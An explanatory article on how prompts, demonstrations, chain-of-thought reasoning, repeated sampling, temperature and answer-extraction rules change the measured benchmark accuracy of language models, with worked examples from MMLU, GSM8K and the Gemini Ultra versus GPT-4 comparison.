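# How demonstrations, step-by-step reasoning, repeated sampling and temperature change the measured accuracy of language models

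## How a test score is produced and where the settings enter

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Evaluators test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report each model's accuracy, the percentage of questions it gets right.

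A model has no single accuracy on a benchmark. Whoever runs the test must decide what text to put before the question, whether the model may reason before answering, how many answers to sample and how much randomness to allow in the sampling. These choices, called the elicitation settings, are separate from both the model and the test, but they can change the score of an unchanged model by several points, sometimes by far more. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert describes a score as a property of the whole system, of which the model is only one part.

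### The prompt

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a convenient test to follow from start to finish because its original procedure is short and evaluators have since changed most of its steps. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with 14,079 questions in the test set. In one mathematics question, 4 daps are worth 7 yaps, 5 yaps are worth 3 baps, and the model must find how many daps 42 baps are worth. The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30. The correct answer is C, because 42 baps are worth 70 yaps, and 70 yaps are worth 40 daps.

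The prompt containing this question opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject. Up to five solved questions follow, each with its correct letter, and then the test question and the word "Answer:". The solved questions are called demonstrations, or shots. A prompt with m of them is an m-shot prompt, and one with none is zero-shot. Demonstrations don't change the model itself. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, a base model trained only to continue text, and the solved questions gave it a pattern to continue. Its largest version scored 43.9% with demonstrations and about 37.7% without, compared with 25% for guessing.

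The wording of the instruction is also a setting, and evaluators usually use it to ask for a chain of thought, which is reasoning text the model writes before its final answer. A model that writes no such text is answering directly. Newer reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought regardless of the prompt, and many have an adjustable effort level.

### Token scores, temperature and the draw

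Models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. After processing the prompt, the model computes one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that this computation involves no chance so long as the model, the prompt and the numerical conditions stay fixed. Chance enters at the next step, when the software turns scores into probabilities and draws a token:

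p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. For simplicity, suppose only three tokens can follow "Answer:", with scores of 2 for C, 1 for B and 0 for A. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probabilities. At other temperatures, the scores are divided by T before the exponentials are taken.

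| T | Scores after division by T | Probability of C | Probability of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.) A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores and a high one narrows them, but the order of the tokens never changes. C is about 7.4 times as likely as B at T = 0.5 and 1.6 times as likely at T = 2.

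The effect of temperature on accuracy depends on whether the most likely answer is correct. C is the correct letter here, so a single draw is correct 87% of the time at T = 0.5 and 51% of the time at T = 2. If B were correct, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 would increase the chance of a correct draw from 12% to 31%.

The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software instead takes the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. In an ideal system, the output is then always the same. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) conclude in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* that the model therefore solves each question either every time or never. At any higher temperature, each question has its own probability of success between 0 and 1.

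Two more settings, both defined in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), shorten the list of candidates before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only C and B at T = 1, where their probabilities add up to 0.91, but keeps all three letters at T = 2. A full description of the draw therefore requires the top-p value as well as the temperature.

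### From tokens to an answer

The chosen token is added to the prompt, and the model computes new scores for the next token. With direct answering, the evaluator may need only one letter. A chain of thought can run to hundreds of tokens, each requiring another draw, and an early mistake becomes part of the text the model continues from. The finished output is called a completion, or sample.

Evaluators also limit the length of the model's output, and a limit that is too low can sharply reduce measured accuracy. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the open model Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics problems, and varied only the maximum number of tokens. Accuracy was 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256, and 93.18% with 1,024. The 256-token limit cut off 59% of the outputs.

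Next, a program has to find the answer in the text. One completion may end with "the answer is C", another with a bracketed letter or with the number 40 and no letter. Most programs search for fixed patterns. Verma applied three such rules to the same saved set of Qwen3-8B outputs. Taking the last number in the response gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking only a number that followed a prescribed marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is", picked up intermediate sums and gave 54.59%. Reasoning models have the same problem, since a long chain of thought may mention several options. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) tested five of these models with five rules and includes a Qwen3-32B output from which different rules extracted different final answers.

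Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D straight after "Answer:" and took the most probable letter as its choice, so they did not need to extract an answer from generated text. Nothing is sampled in this method, so temperature has no effect on it. Other evaluations have the model write out its letter. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models did this when it reran MMLU with the same five demonstrations per subject for every model (*Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, 2024).

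Scoring a model by its written answers and by the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters can give nearly the same result. On 1,000 MMLU questions, with five demonstrations and a model recorded as Qwen3-14B, Verma obtained 75.2% from written answers and 75.8% from letter probabilities. But the letter-probability score fell to 21.1% when the prompt was wrapped in a chat template, the text that marks the turns of a conversation, because the letter did not reliably come at the position where the scoring program looked for it. This fault is easy to notice when the score falls below the level of guessing, but it would not be easy to notice if it affected only a tenth of the questions.

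### From answers to a score

A multiple-choice answer is correct if the extracted letter matches the key. With one completion per question, accuracy is the number of matches divided by N, the number of questions. If an evaluator draws n completions for each question and c of them are correct, that question's score is c/n. The average of these scores over all N questions is pass@1, the average accuracy of a single answer. Other ways to combine several completions measure different things. For example, majority vote scores only the most frequent answer, and pass@k counts a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

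Evaluators use different default settings. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public code libraries that run the same 198-question science test, GPQA-Diamond. Their prompts differ, and their default temperatures are 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, that spread was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of the same setup varied about as much. The settings therefore do not always matter as much as Verma's most extreme results suggest, since those came from setups that had stopped measuring the model's answers properly. However, even sound setups can produce scores that differ enough to reverse a ranking.

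### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4, December 2023

Google compared scores produced under different settings when it introduced Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, as the first to beat human experts on MMLU. Its product page showed Gemini Ultra's 90.0% beside 86.4% for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-4, and Google noted in a footnote that the earlier models' evaluations used different prompting techniques. Gemini Ultra's score was based on 32 sampled chains of thought per question, and GPT-4's on a five-shot prompt. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023), also gives a five-shot score of 83.7% for Gemini Ultra, which is lower than GPT-4's.

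The Gemini Team obtained the 90.0% with a method it called uncertainty-routed chain of thought, rather than an ordinary majority vote. For each question, the model writes 32 chains of thought, each ending in an answer. If the share of chains that agree on the most frequent answer exceeds a threshold, that answer counts. Otherwise, the procedure ignores all 32 and uses the greedy answer, which is the model's single most likely answer without any chain of thought. For example, with a threshold of 60%, C counts if 24 of the 32 chains end in C, but the greedy answer counts if the chains split 13, 11 and 8. The team chose the threshold separately for each model, using validation questions kept apart from the test. It reasoned that when a model's chains of thought contradict one another, they may do worse than the greedy answer.

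*Gemini* contains enough figures to set the two models side by side under four procedures:

| How the answers were obtained | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five demonstrations | 83.7% | 86.4% (previously reported figure) |
| Greedy answer, no chain of thought | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chains of thought, no routing | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 chains of thought, uncertainty-routed | 90.0% | 87.3% |

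GPT-4 leads in the first three rows and Gemini Ultra in the last, the only row where either model passes the 89.8% given for human experts. That figure is a rough estimate, which Hendrycks and colleagues based on top test-takers' results and, where these were missing, educated guesses. GPT-4's two scores without sampled reasoning differ by 2.2 points, nearly as much as the larger leads in the table.

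Routed and unrouted voting treat questions with strong agreement identically, so Gemini Ultra's five-point gain from routing, from 85.0% to 90.0%, must come from the questions without it. On those, its greedy answers were right much more often than its votes. Routed voting differs from greedy answering only on the questions with strong agreement, so the six-point gain over greedy answering, from 84.0% to 90.0%, comes from those questions, where voting was more accurate. GPT-4 gained about three points from voting and nothing further from routing.

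Google's claim was not false, because Gemini Ultra scored higher when both models were tested with the routed procedure, using a threshold tuned for each. But comparing 90.0% with 86.4% made the whole 3.6-point gap look like a difference between the models, when part of it came from the procedure. A reader who saw only those two numbers also could not have known that the order was reversed when both models were tested five-shot.

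### Typical performance and best performance

People disagree over such a comparison partly because an evaluation can measure either how a model usually performs under the conditions in which people use it or how well it can perform when someone has worked to draw out its abilities. Evaluators call the work of drawing out those abilities capability elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, bases the choice of settings on which of these the evaluator wants to measure. A prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what that model could do with a better prompt.

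Safety testers often need to know what a model can do under skilled prompting, because a dangerous ability matters even if it appears only then. This is harder to establish than the model's score under a fixed procedure. Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) illustrates the difficulty with Gemini. Days after Google's announcement, Microsoft published a prompting method called Medprompt, with which GPT-4 narrowly beat Gemini Ultra's MMLU score. The earlier scores had not ruled this out. A score obtained with careful prompting is evidence that a model can do at least that well under that procedure, but a poor score may only mean that nobody has yet found the right prompt.

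Even the plainer procedure differs from ordinary use. Few people put five solved exam questions before their own, and fewer still take a vote among 32 answers. Neither 83.7% nor 90.0% directly measures how often Gemini Ultra would have been right for someone who types a question once and reads the reply.

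## How the number of demonstrations changes accuracy

Adding demonstrations (solved questions) to a prompt can raise a model's accuracy by more than 40 points, but it can also lower accuracy. A shot curve plots accuracy against m, the number of demonstrations. It may jump at the first demonstration and then stay flat, or it may still be rising after a hundred. The curves vary because demonstrations supply several things, and models differ in which of them they lack.

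### What a demonstration can supply

Suppose a model has to sort news articles into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology, and the prompt contains only an article and the word "Category:". The model might reply "football", or write a paragraph about the article. Adding one solved example that ends in "Category: Sports" makes a one-word reply much more likely. Adding an example from each category also shows the model all the allowed labels and the kind of text it has to sort. Examples can also show the rule that links an article to its label, which matters if the model could not have guessed it, for instance because the newspaper files stories about football clubs' finances under Business.

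Demonstrations can raise accuracy because the model learns the rule from them and can do something it could not do before, or only because they show the format or the labels to a model that could already do the task but was not answering in the expected form. A plot of accuracy against the number of demonstrations does not show, on its own, which of these happened.

Researchers call improvement from examples in the prompt in-context learning. One theory of it treats the examples as evidence about which task the model faces. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, write it as

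p(y | x, D) ≈ ∫ p(y | x, h) q(h | D) dh

Here x is the test question, y is an answer, D is the set of demonstrations, h is one hypothesis about what the prompt calls for, and q(h | D) is the weight h receives given D. Suppose there are only two hypotheses for the news task. Under "reply with a label", the model would be right 90% of the time, and under "discuss the article", the grader would never find a correct label. With equal weights, accuracy is 45%. If one example shifts the weights to 95% and 5%, accuracy rises to 85.5%, and further examples can add at most 4.5 points. This produces the common curve that jumps once and then flattens. Under this formula, demonstrations can also lower accuracy, because a set of correct examples may happen to fit a wrong hypothesis better than the right one.

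Other theorists compare the examples to training data and the model's processing of them to a few steps of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. On that view, adding good examples should keep improving accuracy. Neither theory predicts how many points of accuracy a particular model will gain. Qiu and colleagues describe their version as an explanatory abstraction.

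### From GPT-3 to many-shot prompts

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3 and reported that accuracy across its benchmarks tended to rise with the number of demonstrations, with larger models gaining more. GPT-3's gain of about six points on MMLU fits that pattern.

Accuracy was much less stable than such averages suggest. Zhao and colleagues (2021) traced part of this instability to label bias, a model's tendency to predict labels that are common among the examples or appear near the end of the prompt, whatever the test question. Lu and colleagues (2022) changed only the order of the examples, which could change accuracy by up to 30% in some models, according to the summary in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026).

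Min and colleagues (2022) gave models demonstrations with randomly chosen labels. Accuracy fell only a little on several classification tasks, though it should have collapsed if the examples worked mainly by teaching the rule. They concluded that the examples mostly conveyed the format, the possible labels and the kind of input. Later work narrowed this conclusion. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that larger models can learn an unfamiliar link between inputs and labels from the prompt. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that the random-label tests covered only classification.

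When models became able to read much longer prompts, researchers tried hundreds of examples at a time. Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2024 that these many-shot prompts could compete with fine-tuning, which is further training on such examples. Other studies found that the order of the examples mattered less as their number grew, but those studies dealt mostly with classification and simple questions. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that order mattered more as the number of examples grew when problems needed several steps of reasoning.

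### When examples only make the answer readable

Cheng and colleagues showed that a grading fault can produce the entire measured benefit of demonstrations. They tested instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, on the school problems of GSM8K and the competition problems of MATH. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box. The usual grading programs for GSM8K took the last number in the output and often misjudged boxed answers. Models that had seen eight demonstrations tended to copy their closing phrase, "So the answer is", which the programs graded more reliably, so eight demonstrations scored higher than none. Once Cheng and colleagues made the program read the box, the scores without demonstrations rose above all the scores with them.

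Under the old grading, they also replaced the questions in the demonstrations with "xxx", which lowered accuracy somewhat. Replacing the solutions as well lowered it further. But examples containing only "xxx" and the phrase "So the answer is" still beat the zero-shot prompt. These examples contained no arithmetic, so the remaining gain must have come from the format. The gain disappeared when they removed the phrase too.

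With the corrected grader applied to every prompt, most of the recent models scored about the same with eight demonstrations as with none, or worse. This held for seven different ways of choosing the demonstrations. The demonstrations did change which GSM8K questions LLaMA3.1-8B got wrong. It made 183 errors without demonstrations and 182 with eight, but only 91 of the errors were on the same questions. The demonstrations therefore changed the outcome on 183 of the 1,319 questions, while accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

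Dwivedi and Soni found a similar fault when they had five models sort 200 news articles into the four sections above, using temperature 0 and up to eight demonstrations. They measured macro-F1, an average score over the four labels. Missed and wrongly assigned articles both lower it, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | m = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
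| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

The scores for Llama 3.3 70B come from a second version of the label-extraction program. The first version found no label in 76% of the five-shot outputs and gave the model a score of 0.256 instead of 0.785. It failed on only 19.5% of outputs without demonstrations, so it made a moderate drop in the score look much larger. Dwivedi and Soni blame wordy replies that put the label at the end. But the first version, as printed, searches the whole reply for a label, and their 20-token limit would have cut off the reply they quote before it reached one, so the cause of the failures is uncertain.

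The corrected scores also have weaknesses. A prompt with one, two or three examples cannot show all four labels, so label bias may explain some of the dips at small m. Dwivedi and Soni also drew a separate set of examples for each m, so part of the difference between the scores with three and five examples may come from which examples were drawn. With 200 articles, chance could produce gains as large as those of Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini, about four and five points, but the jump of Llama 3.1 8B at the first example was far larger than chance would likely produce. Dwivedi and Soni think the model could already sort the articles but needed to see the format.

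A zero-shot score below the level of guessing is a warning sign here, as it was for the faulty letter-probability scores on MMLU. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) had 12 open models sort Ukrainian news articles into seven topics, a task on which guessing would score about 14%. Mistral 7B scored 6.9% without demonstrations and 54.4% with them. Because 6.9% is worse than guessing, most of its answers without demonstrations were probably in a form the grader could not use. Ovcharov excluded two other models because their outputs were invalid. Across the remaining ten, demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 24 points, or 21 points without Mistral 7B. It is still unclear how much of that gain came from better sorting and how much from better formatting.

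### Gains that better formatting cannot explain

An evaluator can rule out unreadable answers by comparing the probabilities of the allowed answers, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for MMLU. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) scored the main experiment in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* this way, on a task no model could have memorised.

The researchers placed the names of fruits on the points of a hidden grid, such as a four-by-four grid. The prompt lists the fruits met on a random walk of 48 to 80 steps, so consecutive fruits in the list are neighbours on the grid. It then gives a few pairs, such as "lime" and "fig", in which the second fruit lies two places to the right of the first. The model must then name the fruit two places to the right of a new one. To do that reliably, it has to work out the grid's layout from the walk.

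A full demonstration repeats all of this, including the answer, with the fruits in different places. Even the zero-shot prompt therefore contains the pairs that define the task, but it lacks a completed example of working out a map from a walk. Matsutani and colleagues tested three Qwen3 base models on five grid shapes, with 300 questions per shape and up to 32 demonstrations. Every model improved on every shape with more demonstrations, though the gains gradually levelled off. Counting further models, they report gains for nine models from seven families.

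Matsutani and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read from a model's internal activations which fruits were neighbours. It worked about equally well at every m, so the models had built the map even without demonstrations but had mostly failed to use it. In a second test, erasing the map from the activations hurt predictions more when the prompt contained demonstrations. They caution that part of the gain has simpler causes, such as learning to eliminate some of the candidates. Still, the result makes it harder to separate gaining an ability from using one the model already has, because the examples taught no new facts about the grid, yet the models could not do the task without them.

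Correct demonstrations do not help every model on the same task. Qiu and colleagues used ProverQA, a set of logic problems that list facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. Each of their eight demonstrations contained correct reasoning and a correct answer. These are the results on the hardest problems, at temperature 0 and averaged over five draws of examples:

| Model | No demonstrations | Eight demonstrations | Change in points |
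|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | +4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | +16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5% | 74.5% | +18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3% | 75.2% | +15.9 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 61.5% | 70.2% | +8.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | −1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 71.5% | −1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | +5.1 |

The two losses are small, and on problems of medium difficulty all eight models gained, by 1.3 to 19.7 points. The differences between models matter more when comparing them. Gemma-4-31B leads Llama-3.1-70B by 29 points without demonstrations and by 11 with eight. Both figures are valid, but neither measures the gap between the two models in general.

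### Which examples, and in what order

Qiu and colleagues lowered accuracy far more by changing the examples than by adding more of them. They used SST-2, in which a model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and kept the number of demonstrations at 32. In some of these, they edited the sentence to reverse its meaning and changed the label to match, so all the examples were still correct. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" was labeled positive, and the version with "I can't say" was labeled negative.

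With ordinary examples, Llama-2-7B scored 100.0% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.9%. With 32 edited examples, they scored 56.9% and 66.0%, far below their 96.4% and 98.2% with no examples. Formatting did not cause the drop, because the software allowed only the two labels as output. Confusion about the task cannot explain much of it either, because replacing the sentences with irrelevant facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", lowered the scores only to 85.6% and 95.1%. The most likely explanation is that a prompt full of sentences with strongly positive words and negative labels supports a wrong hypothesis, roughly "reverse what the words suggest". Larger models were mostly unaffected, and Llama-3.1-70B stayed at 100%.

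The position of the edited examples also affected accuracy, and the effect differed between the models. When 28 of the 32 examples were edited, Llama-2-7B scored 72.9% with the edited examples scattered at random and 58.1% with them last, just before the test question. Llama-3.1-8B scored higher with them last (92.8%) than with them first (85.2%). A rule that the final examples have the most influence would therefore be wrong for one of these two models.

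Many evaluators pick the examples that most resemble each test question. Chung and colleagues compared the most similar examples with the least similar and averaged the results over five models. The most similar examples worked better on BANKING77, a set of bank customers' questions that models sort by topic. On geometry, number theory and detective stories, the most similar examples did worse than the least similar ones or an unselected set. Bank questions that use the same words usually belong under the same label, but geometry problems with similar wording may need different methods, so a worked solution to one can lead the model to use the wrong method on another.

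The study also tested the same demonstrations in five random orders and measured how much accuracy varied. In classification the variation stayed low, as earlier studies had found, but in reasoning tasks it grew with the number of demonstrations. The study's own ordering method, which arranges worked solutions so that the subject changes gradually, raised accuracy by up to 5.42 points on a mathematics task with 64 demonstrations. A score from one prompt with dozens of worked solutions therefore depends partly on their order.

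### The length of worked solutions in base models

Base models tend to imitate the length of the solutions in the prompt as well as their format. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on an open base model, reports that longer demonstrations generally raised scores on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, though the effect varied between models. The developers then chose demonstrations that gave consistently strong results across several models. Two evaluations labelled "MATH-500, few-shot" may therefore involve quite different amounts of reasoning.

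For harder problems Yandex dropped the demonstrations, because they can hold a model to a length of reasoning that is too short. Its report contains results for three base models on the same programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench, under both procedures. All of them are average single-answer accuracy:

| Base model | One demonstration, T = 0 | No demonstrations, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B | 50.5% | 60.4% |
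| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B | 50.4% | 34.7% |

The three models score about the same with one worked example, but almost 26 points separate the best from the worst without it. Temperature and a penalty on repeated words changed along with the prompt, so the demonstration may not account for the whole difference. But a fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, scored 38.1% with one demonstration and stayed close to zero on the reasoning tests without demonstrations under every setting Yandex tried. Some base models evidently reason at length only after seeing an example, while others score lower with one.

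### Reasoning models

Worked solutions should help reasoning models less than other models, because reasoning models write a long chain of thought without being shown how. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek evaluates its reasoning models without demonstrations because the standard ones may lower their scores, and that OpenAI advises users against chain-of-thought prompts. Cheng and colleagues took some of their demonstrations from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but they tested ordinary instruction-tuned models, so their results do not settle whether demonstrations help reasoning models.

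Wang and colleagues tested whether the usual demonstrations were too poor for reasoning models. They gave five open reasoning models two hard tests, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. For each question, they searched a collection of 114,000 problems for the closest matches and put one to three of them in the prompt, with full solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy fell for every model on both tests, and it fell further with each added demonstration. On AIME, it fell by roughly 6 to 16% with one demonstration and by up to 35% with three. On GPQA-Diamond, it fell by 1 to 5% with one and by 4 to 8% with three.

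The paper does not say whether these are percentage points or proportions of the original score. One of the models, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scores 42% on AIME without demonstrations. A drop of 35 percentage points would leave it at 7%, while a relative drop of 35% would leave it at about 27%. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points. The direction of the effect is consistent across models and tests, but its size is uncertain.

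From reading the models' outputs, Wang and colleagues identify two causes. They call the first semantic misguidance: when an example resembles the test question, the model treats the two as the same problem and copies steps. In their illustration both problems involve the digits 1 to 8, and the model carries over the idea of splitting them into two groups that each add up to about 18. The test problem asks about divisibility by 22, which the model neglected to analyse. (This illustration is weaker than it looks. If a number uses each of those digits once and is divisible by 11, the digits in odd places and those in even places must indeed add up to 18 each, so the copied step was unjustified but true.)

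The other cause is that the model failed to transfer the method. One example shows how to turn a rule about neighbours into an explicit list of forbidden pairs. The test problem allows two people to sit next to each other but forbids three occupied chairs in a row, so the same method would produce a list of forbidden triples. The model skipped the list and solved an easier problem in which no two people may sit next to each other.

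The examples may also have lowered accuracy simply by using up tokens the model needed for its own work. The solutions by DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens of reasoning and 750 of final answer for the AIME prompts. Wang and colleagues allowed at most about 32,000 tokens in all, so three average examples would fill about 21,000 and leave the model about 11,000. A model that ran out of tokens would lose accuracy however good the examples were, as Qwen3-8B did on GSM8K when Verma shortened its output limit.

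Wang and colleagues first tried removing the example after the model had reasoned with it in view. The model then wrote its answer from the question and that reasoning alone. This recovered some of the lost accuracy but did not reach the zero-shot level. In their full method, Insight-to-Solve, the model compares the example's question with the test question, extracts the strategies that should carry over, and then solves the test question with only these notes. A longer version also has the model check and revise its reasoning. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 42.0% with no example to 48.0% with the short version and 51.3% with the long one. A 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 54.0% and 60.0%, respectively.

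Those gains took extra computation, which can raise accuracy without any examples, so Wang and colleagues compared their method with majority votes. On AIME, a vote among three answers gave the two models 46.7% and 51.3%, less than the short version. A vote among 32 answers gave 52.0% and 62.0%, slightly more than the long version. On GPQA-Diamond, the long version beat the 32-answer vote for two of three models. The remedy stops the examples from doing harm, but there is little evidence that they then add much beyond what extra sampling would provide.

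In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung and colleagues found that reasoning models improved with more worked solutions, which appears to contradict the findings above. On geometry problems from MATH, Qwen3-14B scored 66.18% with 16 demonstrations and 73.07% with 128, and its reasoning became 24% shorter. With 128 demonstrations and its reasoning mode switched off, it scored 65.76%. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B also improved, while the accuracy of models without a reasoning mode changed inconsistently and sometimes fell.

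The two findings can both be true. The geometry comparison starts at 16 demonstrations, so it does not show whether 16 were better than none. Chung and colleagues also used the much shorter solutions supplied with the dataset, and their main curves did not rely on matching examples to each question, while Wang and colleagues chose the examples most similar to each test question, a method that did badly on reasoning tasks when Chung and colleagues tried it. A reasoning model could lose accuracy when shown one long solution to a deceptively similar problem and still benefit from a hundred short solutions that cover a subject.

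*Absurd World* (2026) reports smaller losses on a test built from puzzles in which the rules of the everyday world have changed. DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved every puzzle without demonstrations and between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules. Because the model already scored 100% without demonstrations, the test could show only harm from adding them.

### What decides the shape of the curve

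The kind of model matters most when there are few demonstrations. Accuracy can jump with the first example for base models and some small instruction-tuned ones, because the example shows them the format they lacked. Worked solutions can also improve the reasoning of weak or old models. When Cheng and colleagues repeated their corrected comparison with LLaMA2-7B, Qwen-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, all three gained clearly from demonstrations. They attribute the lack of gain in newer models to training data that already contained so many worked solutions that a few more add nothing.

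Training also affects how long accuracy keeps rising as demonstrations are added. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) describes a model trained to learn from long lists of examples drawn from tables of data. Its accuracy rose by over 15% between 8 and 512 demonstrations. Over the same range, GPT-5-mini gained about 4.7% and o3-mini about 1.8%, and o3-mini's accuracy fell after 64. General-purpose models may therefore level off early because they cannot make use of more examples, even when those examples contain useful information.

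Demonstrations help more when a task is new, because a model's training cannot have covered a rule that somebody has just invented. The fruit grids are the clearest example. Even on new tasks, the gains slow down as the number of demonstrations grows. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy on unfamiliar algebra tasks levelled off at around 10 demonstrations and mostly declined beyond 50.

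Ovcharov's results appear to conflict with this. Demonstrations raised scores by an average of 24 points when models sorted news by topic, but by only 3.4 points when they predicted the outcomes of Ukrainian court cases, surely the less familiar task. However, to fit the prompts into the smaller models, Ovcharov cut each legal demonstration to 300 characters, from cases that typically run to between 5,000 and 30,000. An example that short can show the model what the possible outcomes are called but can hardly show why a court reached one of them, so the experiment provides little evidence about how complete cases would have affected the scores.

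Llama 3.3 70B lost between 12 and 27 points of accuracy with two or more demonstrations in Dwivedi and Soni's test, but only 2.5 points on Ovcharov's news task. There it fell from 58.3% to 55.9%, a difference of five articles out of 204. When Ovcharov kept the demonstrations in the prompt but blocked the model from using them when answering, accuracy rose to 59.3%, or seven more articles. This hints that the content of the examples, rather than the length of the prompt, lowered accuracy, but seven articles are too few to be sure. Both tests gave the same model (compressed to save memory in Ovcharov's case) a similar task, but differences in language, number of topics and examples were enough to make one drop much larger than the other.

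## Reasoning before answering compared with answering directly

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition mathematics problems. The model solved 45.2% when it had to answer immediately and 90.6% when it had 12,000 tokens for reasoning first. Few other settings change a score that much, but reasoning first makes almost no difference on many kinds of question and lowers accuracy on some.

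### What the written steps add

Suppose a school buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils and gives 13 pencils to each of 9 classes. How many pencils are left? A model that answers directly has to produce 291 straight after reading the question. A model that reasons first might write "17 × 24 = 408. 9 × 13 = 117. 408 − 117 = 291. The answer is 291."

Writing out the steps first is easier because nearly all of these models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can compute for each token. To answer directly, the model must do both multiplications and the subtraction in one pass through the layers. It can do the multiplications in parallel, but the subtraction has to wait for their results.

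Once the model has written "408", that number becomes input to the first layer, and the model can use all its layers again for the next step. Writing 30 tokens gives it 30 passes through the layers, one after another. The text also stores results, so the model can look up 408 when it reaches the subtraction and does not have to keep it in its internal activations while it works on 9 × 13.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats a model without a chain of thought as a single pass and derives a ceiling on its accuracy for a given task. The same ceiling applies to models trained to reason internally, if they answer in one pass. When a task is easy enough for one pass, removing the chain of thought does not reduce accuracy.

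A written step can also be wrong, and the model will usually build on the mistake. If each of the three steps above is correct 98% of the time, and the answer is correct only when all three are, accuracy is about 94%. That would be a large improvement for a model that gets 60% of such questions right when answering directly, but a small loss for one that gets 97% right.

### The first gains

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) compared ordinary demonstrations with demonstrations that contained worked solutions. Eight worked solutions in the prompt raised the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model on GSM8K from about 18% to about 57%. Small models gained nothing because the steps they wrote were fluent but often wrong.

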